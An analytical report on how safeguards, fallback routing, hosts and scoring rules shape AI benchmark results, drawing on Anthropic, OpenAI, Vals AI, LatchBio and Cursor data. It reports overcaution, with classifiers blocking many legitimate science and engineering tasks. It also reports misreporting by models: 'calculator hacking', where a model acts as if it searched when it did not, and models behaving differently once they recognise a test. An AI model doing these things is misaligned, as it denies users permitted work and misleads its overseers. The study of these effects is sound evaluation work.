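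- Opus 4.8 made a small model's training run about 33 times faster, while its predecessor reached 51 times. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best.
- When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the score of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and that of Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

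Most of these differences are small, and none would have changed a risk judgement by itself. They matter most when a model is near a threshold, as Mythos 5 was for CB-2.

Outside testers have met the same limit. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper bound on the model's ability to automate AI research. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not establish an upper bound from them. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. The UK AISI, which tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks, said that a larger token budget would probably have improved the results.

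Testing a model without safeguards can also overstate its danger. The UK AISI's networks had no active defenders, and Claude simulated the targets of the influence campaign. The helpful-only model scored so close to the maximum against these targets that the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for this reason and because simulated people may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

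### The objection that nobody can use this model

Critics of ungated testing point out that it evaluates a product most people cannot get. A helpful-only model is further still from what people can use, since even the vetted users of Mythos 5 get a model trained to refuse some requests.

Risk assessors can accept all of this because they use the score to decide who should get the model and which safeguards it needs. The public version is the wrong one to test for that purpose. The objection applies only when someone uses the same score to choose a product.

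Anthropic's own tables make it easy to mistake the score of a restricted model for that of the model a reader can use. The launch table for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. It lists 28.6% for Mythos 5 and 27.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but has no figure for Fable 5. A physicist without access to Mythos 5 might conclude that the Anthropic model she can buy is better than GPT-5.5, but the table doesn't compare those two. On ExploitBench, Anthropic warned that its results, obtained with all safeguards off, may not be comparable with leaderboard entries for products as their makers deploy them.

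## The case for testing the system as users receive it

Someone choosing a product needs to know how well it will do their work through the account, host and settings they will use. On this view, a benchmark score applies only to the exact system tested, and a tester who changes any part of that system has to measure again. A stronger version holds that the test tasks should also come from real use.

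### What counts as one system

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) defines the system under test by eight components. All three authors work at Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses.

| Component | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact revision |
| Serving route | Host, with automatic switching to other hosts turned off |
| Precision | Number format of the weights, such as 8-bit or 16-bit |
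| Reasoning effort | The setting used |
| Envelope | Observed limits on input, output, images and tool calls |
| Tools | The software behind each tool the model can call |
| Output contract | The format an answer must have |
| Harness | The program that runs the test |

Under this definition, the same weights on two hosts count as two systems, and a tester may not combine their results in one row. Safeguards do not get a separate row. Stenstrom and colleagues treat differences between providers' safety systems as part of what they measure. For a gated model, the record should also include the access tier and whether flagged requests went to a fallback model.

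The case for testing the system as users receive it is strongest for models with closed weights. Anyone can choose the host and numerical precision for running an open model, but the developer of a closed model controls those choices, so outsiders cannot test the weights alone. Outside testers can therefore compare open and closed models only as served systems.

### Checking the route before scoring

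The IB² test has 128 tasks in seven suites, covering spreadsheets, documents, charts, tool use and a database of ten million rows. Fixed rules check 987 points in the answers. A single task may require 13 images in one request, or an answer longer than 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Before sending any of these tasks, the tester runs ten checks with invented requests. Seven of them establish whether the route can do the work:

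- The intended model and host respond.
- The advertised context length matches the plan, and the request carries the planned output limit.
- The answer follows a strict JSON format, which other software can read.
- All 13 images arrive unchanged.
- The model picks the right tool from a list of 25.
- It continues correctly after receiving the tool's result.
- It finishes an answer of more than 32,768 tokens.

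The other three checks cover records of the model's reasoning, records of usage and cost, and data retention. A route that fails a check gets no score rather than a zero, because a zero would wrongly suggest that the model had tried the tasks and got them wrong. If a route passes the checks but cuts off an answer during the test, the failure counts, because a customer would have had the same problem.

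A pair of GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.AI passed all ten checks but then gave 24 answers in the wrong format. In 23 of these, the model had wrapped valid JSON in ordinary prose. A business whose software strips out the surrounding text could have used most of them. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the pair's score of 41.10 therefore depends partly on how strict the evaluators chose to be.

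### Keeping failures in the score

Each task is worth up to 100 points, and the total is the average of the seven suite averages. A missing answer earns zero, while an answer in the wrong format earns credit for its usable parts. If a connection fails, the harness resends the request up to three times. A failure that persists stays in the main score, and the result of any later retry appears separately. The software that chooses what to retry has no access to information about which answers are correct, so nobody can use retries to replace wrong answers.

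IB² also counts a refusal as a failure, which makes it a strict score. This did not affect Fable 5's score, because the model returned a usable answer to all 128 business tasks.

The eleven systems failed to give a valid answer in 138 of 1,408 attempts. Excluding those failures changes the systems' ranking considerably, as these five show.

| System | Failures | Score with failures | Score without failures |
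|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 88.34 (1st) | 89.03 (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 87.37 (2nd) | 87.37 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 78.65 (5th) | 90.10 (1st) |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 72.99 (8th) | 86.72 (4th) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 68.27 (9th) | 79.12 (7th) |

There is little evidence behind Luna's rise to first place. The suite scores imply that it completed only one of the 12 database tasks, earning 87.5 points. In the other 11, it used up its allowance of tool calls without giving a final answer. Leaving out those failures raises its database score from 7.29 to 87.5, which would badly mislead a company that needs database work done.

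### The same weights on different hosts

In July 2026 Stenstrom and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two hosts at the same 8-bit precision. It scored 26.12 on DeepInfra and 62.25 on CoreWeave. They later found that DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. The model scored 68.27 on a third host, which passed all ten checks.

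The evaluators did not finish the full set of checks until August 13, after the first two runs, so they identified both limits in hindsight. They also ran the test only once on each host.

The image limit probably does not explain the whole gap. It affects two suites, scanned documents and charts, which together contributed about 24 points to the third host's total. Even if DeepInfra had scored zero on both, that would explain only about 24 of the 42 points between the two hosts. Other faults on the route or chance variation between runs could account for the remaining 18 or so.

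The second comparison used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, with the same revision, 16-bit precision and reasoning effort on both hosts. It scored 77.38 on RunPod and 82.54 on AkashML. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.11 to 10.60 points, accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs.

Several other things differed between the two runs. The evaluators reached RunPod directly but bought access to AkashML through OpenRouter, a reseller. They updated their harness between runs, and the two hosts used different software to read the model's tool calls. Two requests on AkashML succeeded only after the harness resent them, and the records do not show which tasks they belonged to. Stenstrom and colleagues estimate that these requests could have moved the score by up to 2.86 points. They attribute the difference in scores to the whole setup and have designed a study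 to separate the causes, but have not yet run it.

These results show that a host can make a model fail tasks it could otherwise do, but they do not show how large the effect usually is. With its lower score, Qwen3.8-27B would have come fifth of eleven instead of fourth. A buyer can still reasonably take a score from another host as a first estimate, unless a hard limit or a gate would stop the buyer's tasks altogether.

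### Equal settings or each product's own settings

Settings alone can matter more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, uses a plain harness so that models compete on equal terms and their weaknesses are easy to see. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long.

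OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in its own products. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but any API customer can use the same two settings.

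According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings of this kind but ruled out harnesses built specially for the benchmark. He thought it might be unfair if each provider uses different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Researchers who want to compare models under identical conditions have good reason to prefer the plain harness. A test with the product's own settings is more useful to customers, since ChatGPT does not discard its reasoning after every step when they use it.

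### Why the tasks matter too

A tester can specify a system in full and still give it the wrong tasks. Stenstrom and colleagues wrote the IB² tasks themselves and keep them sealed, so outsiders cannot check them. They did not base requirements such as the 13 images on a survey of what businesses ask for. They also developed the test on Iterate's own systems, although none of those appears in the ranking. Each system ran only once, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs. The evaluators treat the top nine systems, which scored between 88.34 and 68.27, as one group because the narrow gaps that might divide them are no longer reliable after correcting for 55 pairwise comparisons. Four of the seven suites no longer separate the best systems.

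The document tasks in IB² are probably too easy to represent office work. Each packet has 30 pages and always contains the evidence needed, and the leading systems scored above 90 on text documents. Frontier systems do far worse on OfficeQA Pro, where they first have to find the evidence in a large archive of US Treasury documents.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

One way to get realistic tasks is to reuse what people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

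1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

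The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. In the main test, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, including hateful content and lying about tool use. They improved the method after the model's release but finalised the forecasts before looking at the actual rates.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

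Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and even a crude forecast would put them in roughly the right order. Compared with assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It did better in the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, with the smaller error in 8 of them. A developer with good records of its current model would therefore gain most from the simulation when the next model behaves differently.

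The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

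Testing with real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. When GPT-5.2 was used to judge whether transcripts came from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The method has so far been most useful for consumer chat. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Tasks with many tool calls are harder to simulate, because the new model may request a file or web page that nobody saved. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding work, a second model imitated the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated runs at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original conversation, the code and past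 tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

Outsiders lack recent conversations of this kind. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own data.

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour rather than capability. Capability would be harder to measure this way because real requests don't come with correct answers to grade against. A developer could more easily use the method to estimate how often each group of customers will trigger a new gate, though the researchers did not test this.

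### CursorBench: tasks from real coding work

The missing answer key is less of a problem in coding, because programmers save the solutions they accept. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains how Cursor, whose coding tool works with models from many developers, uses these solutions to measure capability. The company built its benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real prompt and a solution that worked.

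The prompts are short and often vague, unlike the detailed bug reports in most public benchmarks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to detect the mistake. Because many solutions can be acceptable, AI agents grade them.

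Jain gives two further reasons for using private tasks from real work. Public benchmarks mostly test bug fixing, which is only part of what developers ask for. Many also use public code that models may have seen in training. Cursor replaces or adds tasks every few months and checks the results against controlled experiments with live users. In one experiment, Cursor removed its tool's semantic search, which finds code by meaning, to see where developers missed it. Such experiments can reveal changes that a grader scores highly but users dislike.

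Cursor's leaderboard of December 2026 gives a separate score for each effort level:

| Model | Effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Low | 53.4% | $4.26 |
| Fable 5.2 | Max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 23.0% | $0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Reporting a single figure per model would hide this trade-off. A team using Fable 5.2 would pay about eleven times as much to gain eight percentage points, which may be worthwhile only for its hardest problems.

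CursorBench's tasks come from engineers at one software company, whose work may differ from software work at a bank or hospital. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be meaningful, but the leaderboard doesn't list the number of tasks, which readers would need to calculate the margin of error.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but led on CursorBench. Cursor trained the model to work with its own tool, so the lead may be real for Cursor's customers. It may also come from a test that resembles the training too closely. Only independent tests on new tasks in the same tool could distinguish these explanations.

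### Obstacles to testing from outside

Testing a live product means sending the questions to the company that runs it. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic required users to let it keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private questions.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Access requires a controlled process, such as a review after an automatic flag, and Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days.

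These protections don't fully meet a benchmark maintainer's concern. A private test loses its value if its questions leak, and even if the provider retains no data, the maintainer has to trust the provider. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one compromise for an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. The organisers have sent the semi-private tasks to commercial APIs, so those tasks carry some risk of leakage.

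ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. Its *Results* lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize must have found acceptable terms or used tasks it was willing to expose.

Business customers objected to the retention rule too. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It also announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Organisations without the exemption from retention still face the 30-day rule, so an independent tester may have to accept terms that a large customer can avoid.

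Contracts can also hinder testing. The third host in the Qwen3.6-27B comparison prohibits benchmarking in its public terms, so Stenstrom and colleagues withheld its name. Without the name, nobody else can repeat that test, and the published result lacks one of the eight components that their definition requires. They found no explicit ban on publishing comparative research in the public terms of the companies they did name. Testers can ask for written permission, and buyers can treat a ban on benchmarking as a reason to choose another host.

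Three access tiers, two surfaces and five effort levels already make 30 possible systems, but a buyer needs to test only those it might use. Running Fable 5 through all 128 IB² tasks cost $89.02. Long coding tasks can cost much more. At the CursorBench average cost per task for Fable 5.2 on maximum effort, 100 tasks would cost about $4,800. A company that builds its own test also needs enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance.

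The most persistent difficulty is that a provider can change a system after the test. Anthropic can adjust Fable 5's filters at any time, and a host can change its software or hardware without telling customers. Stenstrom and colleagues require any addition to a run to match the original test plan exactly. This rule prevents testers from mixing setups by mistake, but it cannot detect a change the host doesn't disclose.

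In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the product's standing instructions and changes in what users asked may each explain part of this. Testers can account for this variation by dating each score and repeating a small fixed set of tasks at intervals, ideally with the same kind of account and settings that users have.

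## What safeguards do to scores, by topic and access tier

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so any difference between their scores on the same test comes from the gates or from chance. The differences range from almost nothing on ordinary software repairs to the entire score on cyberattacks. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with the gates set to block, the model made no progress. Anthropic concluded that with the fallback switched on, it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Most work falls between these extremes, where the score also depends on how the evaluator scores a flagged task.

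### Blended and strict scores from the same runs

Vals AI calculated blended and strict scores from the same runs, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scoring rule. It used only Opus 4.8 as the fallback in June, but tested Fable 5.1 with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks in September. The June strict scores come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Benchmark | Model | Blended | Strict | Difference |
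|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.84 |
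| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

The overall score barely moved in June. Either the gates rarely fired on the tasks in the Vals Index, or Opus 4.8 rarely solved the tasks it took over. Opus 4.8 scored only about five points below Fable 5 on the same index, so the gates probably fired on well under 1% of the tasks.

On GPQA Diamond, the strict rule lowered Fable 5's score by 37.62 percentage points, moving it from second place to 94th. That drop equals the share of questions the gates flagged times the fallback's accuracy on those questions. If the fallback, Opus 4.8, answered 93.18% of them correctly, matching the overall accuracy, the gates flagged 37.62 ÷ 93.18, or about 40%, of the 198 questions, which is about 80.

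The estimate hardly depends on that assumption. The gates must have flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower bound is the share flagged if Opus 4.8 answered every flagged question correctly. The upper bound is the share flagged if Fable 5 answered every unflagged question correctly, in which case 55.56% of the questions went unflagged.

The strict score is therefore almost no evidence of how much science Fable 5 knows. So many questions were flagged that a model that knew every answer would have scored at most 62.4%. A developer who calls the API without a fallback would still get that poor result.

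The blended score can hide the gate's effect when the fallback model also does well on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered at least 85% of the flagged GPQA questions correctly, which hid nearly all of the gate's effect. Vals AI's blended score for Fable 5 was less than a point below the 94.1% Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. The loss can be larger on harder biology questions. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, Anthropic measured 46.1% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would score about 40% if every question went to the fallback.

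For two of the September benchmarks, Vals AI also counted the tasks on which a fallback model helped. On SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), a fallback model helped on 195 of the 262 tasks. The blended score of 22.90% corresponds to 60 solved tasks, and the strict score of 10.69% to 28. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, an unflagged-only score of 42%, while the runs with a fallback solved 32 of 195, or 16%.

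The same calculation for Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives 211 of 244 tasks (86%) without a fallback and 16 of 23 (70%) with one. Scores on the two legal benchmarks fell by about a point each, an eighth of the score on Harvey's benchmark, although law is not a restricted topic.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9 on the ten-test version of its index then in use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, Fable 5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 about 46%. Safeguards flagged 9% of the questions, and Fable 5's score includes Opus 4.8's answers to them. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, its answers contributed about four points (0.09 × 46). A strict score, which gives no credit for flagged questions, would then be about 49%, and Fable 5's lead would shrink from seven points to three.

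For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The June figure of about 8% is a share of tasks rather than tokens, so the drop does not mean that the gates fired half as often.

Counting by episode and counting by turn can give very different results. In September, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. In multi-agent tests, the fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of episodes but less than 1% of all turns. An evaluator who counted each of those episodes as a failure could give the system at most 28%, even though Fable 5.1 took over 99% of the turns. For long tasks, a strict score may depend more on how often a gate fires than on how much work the tested model did.

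### Why flagged and unflagged tasks are different samples

The gates on SRE Bench select tasks by topic and length, so the tasks that go to the fallback models may be harder or easier than the ones that stay with Fable 5.1. A fallback model also sometimes starts from half-finished work. The 42% and 16% are therefore not directly comparable as scores of Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks.

Agents' Last Exam has the same problem. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, describes version 1.1 as 122 long tasks from 55 industries. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined rate of 22.0%. The evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of tasks.

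These numbers are inconsistent. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding. The 35% may count every task with any refusal, while the 17.6% may cover only tasks that the fallback model finished. Repeated attempts or different weights could also explain the mismatch. The combined rate and the refusal rate therefore shouldn't be used in the same calculation.

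GPT-5.5's scores give a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder, since Anthropic's gates did not affect that model. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed without diversion and 24.0% of the full set, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks, whichever diversion rate is right. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, which suggests that the change of model caused Fable 5's lower rate on them.

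This evidence is weak, however. If the June test had about 122 tasks, with one attempt at each, and 35% were diverted, the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% would have a standard error of more than seven points, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap.

Selection can be extreme in biology. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts without a fallback. On one therapeutics benchmark, the system answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Comparing its accuracy on those seven with Opus 5's accuracy on all 100 would be meaningless. LatchBio considered even a general comparison difficult because the remaining samples were small and differed in difficulty, so it described individual tasks instead. In one, the model had to count the large changes in a person's genome. Fable 5.1 correctly set the cutoff for a large change at 50 letters of DNA,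 while Opus 5 did not.

LatchBio also found large differences within biology:

- The system refused every long task and nearly every task in the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks.
- It almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity or how microbes resist drugs.
- It also refused some work with less obvious risks, such as interpreting how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug.
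- It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and rarely refused to write the code for a statistical method.

Flag rates differ within biology, so a single rate for the field would mislead both a virologist and someone who studies mice. Even the rate on one benchmark depends on the harness, the software around the model. On SpatialBench-Verified, the system refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. A strict score, which counts refusals as failures, could therefore reach at most 51% in Pi and 83% in Claude Code. With Opus 5, however, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

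On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost at once, which LatchBio took as a sign that a classifier had flagged the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these later refusals, it had opened a file in a format used for biological measurements, so the data may have triggered the classifier. LatchBio recommends a fallback model so that users do not lose this work.

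Testers can avoid the sampling problem by running the same tasks under two sets of safeguards. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, did this when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and then re-released it with added safeguards. The model's score fell from 61.33% to 59.33% on the part of Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark that tests connecting software systems, and from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part that tests finding faults from the logs and measurements of running software. The average of the two fell from 65.5% to 54.8%.

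Scores on a separate Mercor benchmark of office-type agent work hardly changed, from 246 of 480 tasks solved before the re-release to 243 after. Almost all of the score loss from the new safeguards was on fault-finding tasks. SRE Bench covers similar work, and 74% of its tasks needed a fallback, probably because a classifier can't easily distinguish investigating a broken server from breaking into one.

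### What Anthropic's own comparisons show

Anthropic can make a cleaner comparison because it can run the same tasks on both tiers. The June system card gives scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on only four benchmarks. The table below lists those four and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which comes from the September card for the 5.1 models. The last column shows how much of Mythos's lead over the Opus model disappeared when the safeguards were on.

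| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Opus | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 59% |

The Opus model is Opus 4.8 in the first four rows and Opus 5 in the last. Small leads make the shares imprecise, but they clearly differ between kinds of coding work. Someone who repairs ordinary software gets almost the full benefit of the stronger model, while someone who works on the kinds of task in Terminal-Bench may lose more than half of it.

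The four June pairs leave out the topics that the gates affect most. Anthropic published biology scores only for Mythos 5. It left Fable 5 out of its cybersecurity results because the classifiers fired in every test. It also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench because the classifiers block the reconstruction of compiled programs. By September it had published a ProgramBench score for Fable 5, 86.3%, against 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

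For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported that a classifier fired in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 then took over. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5 overall. If both tiers did equally well on the other trials, Fable 5's success rate on the trials where the classifier fired would have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's (3.7 ÷ 0.209). This is more than three times the overall gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

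The gates may have caught the tasks on which the stronger model helps most, or Opus 4.8 may have done poorly on half-finished work. Chance may also have played a part. Each tier had 445 trials, so if the trials are independent, the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

The September gap is larger and rests on more trials. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 attempted each task ten times and Fable 5.1 attempted each 15 times. Anthropic gave a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for every model. The usual formula for independent trials gives 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.1, so the standard error of the difference is

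√(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.5 points

The blogger paddo (2026) argued in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the 5.1-point gap is real because each score has a standard error of about two points. The gap is about twice its own standard error, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 10 points, so those numbers alone only just support the claim.

The gates very likely lower these scores, though the size of the loss remains uncertain. Both tiers attempted the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the error for this set of tasks is probably smaller than 2.5 points. Fable 5 also scored below Mythos 5 on the same benchmark, at 42% against 45%, and the June gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was in the same direction.

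According to a footnote on the September launch page, quoted by paddo, the gap comes from tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Users of the retuned safeguards may therefore lose less than five points. Paddo says that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity and that the classifier reacted to graphics-chip code and proof software. The list of subjects makes a false alarm plausible, but the footnote does not identify the tasks.

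The September card puts each pair of models in a single column, headed "Claude Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1" for the newer pair. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives Fable 5.1's score first and Mythos 5.1's in brackets. Most other rows have one number, and readers have to look in the detailed sections to learn which tier produced it. The 81.2% for SWE-bench Pro, for example, is Fable 5.1's score.

The column also mixes scoring rules. On two of the benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 a zero for every task where safeguards intervened, as paddo notes. The Terminal-Bench score, however, includes help from the fallback. A customer who uses the fallback might therefore do somewhat better than the published 31.4% on AutomationBench.

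### Which users face which safeguards

The score that applies to a user depends on both access tier and topic. The table shows Anthropic's arrangements when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its sources are the system card, paddo's account of the launch and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

| Model and tier | Who can use it | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
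| Opus 5 | General public | May search source code for flaws; some other requests fall back | Questions do not fall back as they do in Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | General public | May search source code for flaws; exploits, penetration testing and work on compiled programs go to Opus 4.8 | Flagged requests go to Opus 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted US organisations | Not relaxed by this programme | Safeguards relaxed |
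| Mythos 5.1, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security users, "in the near future" | Safeguards relaxed | Not relaxed by this programme |
| Claude Security, powered by Mythos 5.1 | Enterprise customers | Scans code for flaws and suggests patches | Outside the product's purpose |

OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity and reroutes some flagged requests from users outside it, so testers of its models face the same choice of scoring rule.

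One model name can cover several rows of this table. A vetted biologist, for example, can't use a Mythos 5.1 cybersecurity score to predict what she would get if she asked about malware. Claude Security is even harder to match with a benchmark because its customers receive the model's findings but cannot give it their own tasks. An ExploitBench score is therefore at best indirect evidence of how well the scanner works.

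A biologist outside the vetted programme could use Opus 5 from the start, since most of her flagged requests to Fable 5.1 would end up with Opus 5. This would avoid a switch halfway through an analysis, but she would lose Fable 5.1's better reasoning on the requests it would have answered. LatchBio's results suggest that this loss would matter more for work on mice than for work on viruses.

Users in an access tier may still face obstacles. On Hacker News, one person who claimed to be in the cybersecurity programme wrote that Fable was still unusable for designing systems that detect attacks. Another wrote that Anthropic lifts safeguards for organisations but not for individual users. These are only two anecdotes, as paddo points out. A buyer can test for such obstacles by sending a few dozen typical requests from its own account before relying on a score for its tier.

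### How the fallback affects alignment scores

When a gate switches a conversation to a fallback model, the user gets that model's behaviour as well as its abilities. The switch can therefore affect results on alignment tests as well as capability tests. Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, for example by refusing harmful requests and not deceiving people.

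Anthropic examined this effect in an automated audit of the 5.1 models. One AI model played the user in about 720 scenarios and simulated the results of any tool calls, while another scored the tested system's behaviour. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and fallback models on. It ran Mythos 5.1 without the cybersecurity classifiers or any fallback, so the remaining classifiers could only end a conversation.

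Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several measures. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. It found similar small declines when Opus 5 used a fallback. On requests for disallowed cyberattacks, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher because it lacked those classifiers.

The audit compares two whole systems, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the fallback models themselves. A block ends the conversation before the tested system can misbehave later, while a fallback lets the next model continue and possibly misbehave. Mythos 5.1 might have looked a little worse if it had also had to continue after every flag. Running Mythos 5.1 without classifiers on exactly the conversations that Fable 5.1 handed over would separate the effect of the fallback models from the effect of continuing the conversation.

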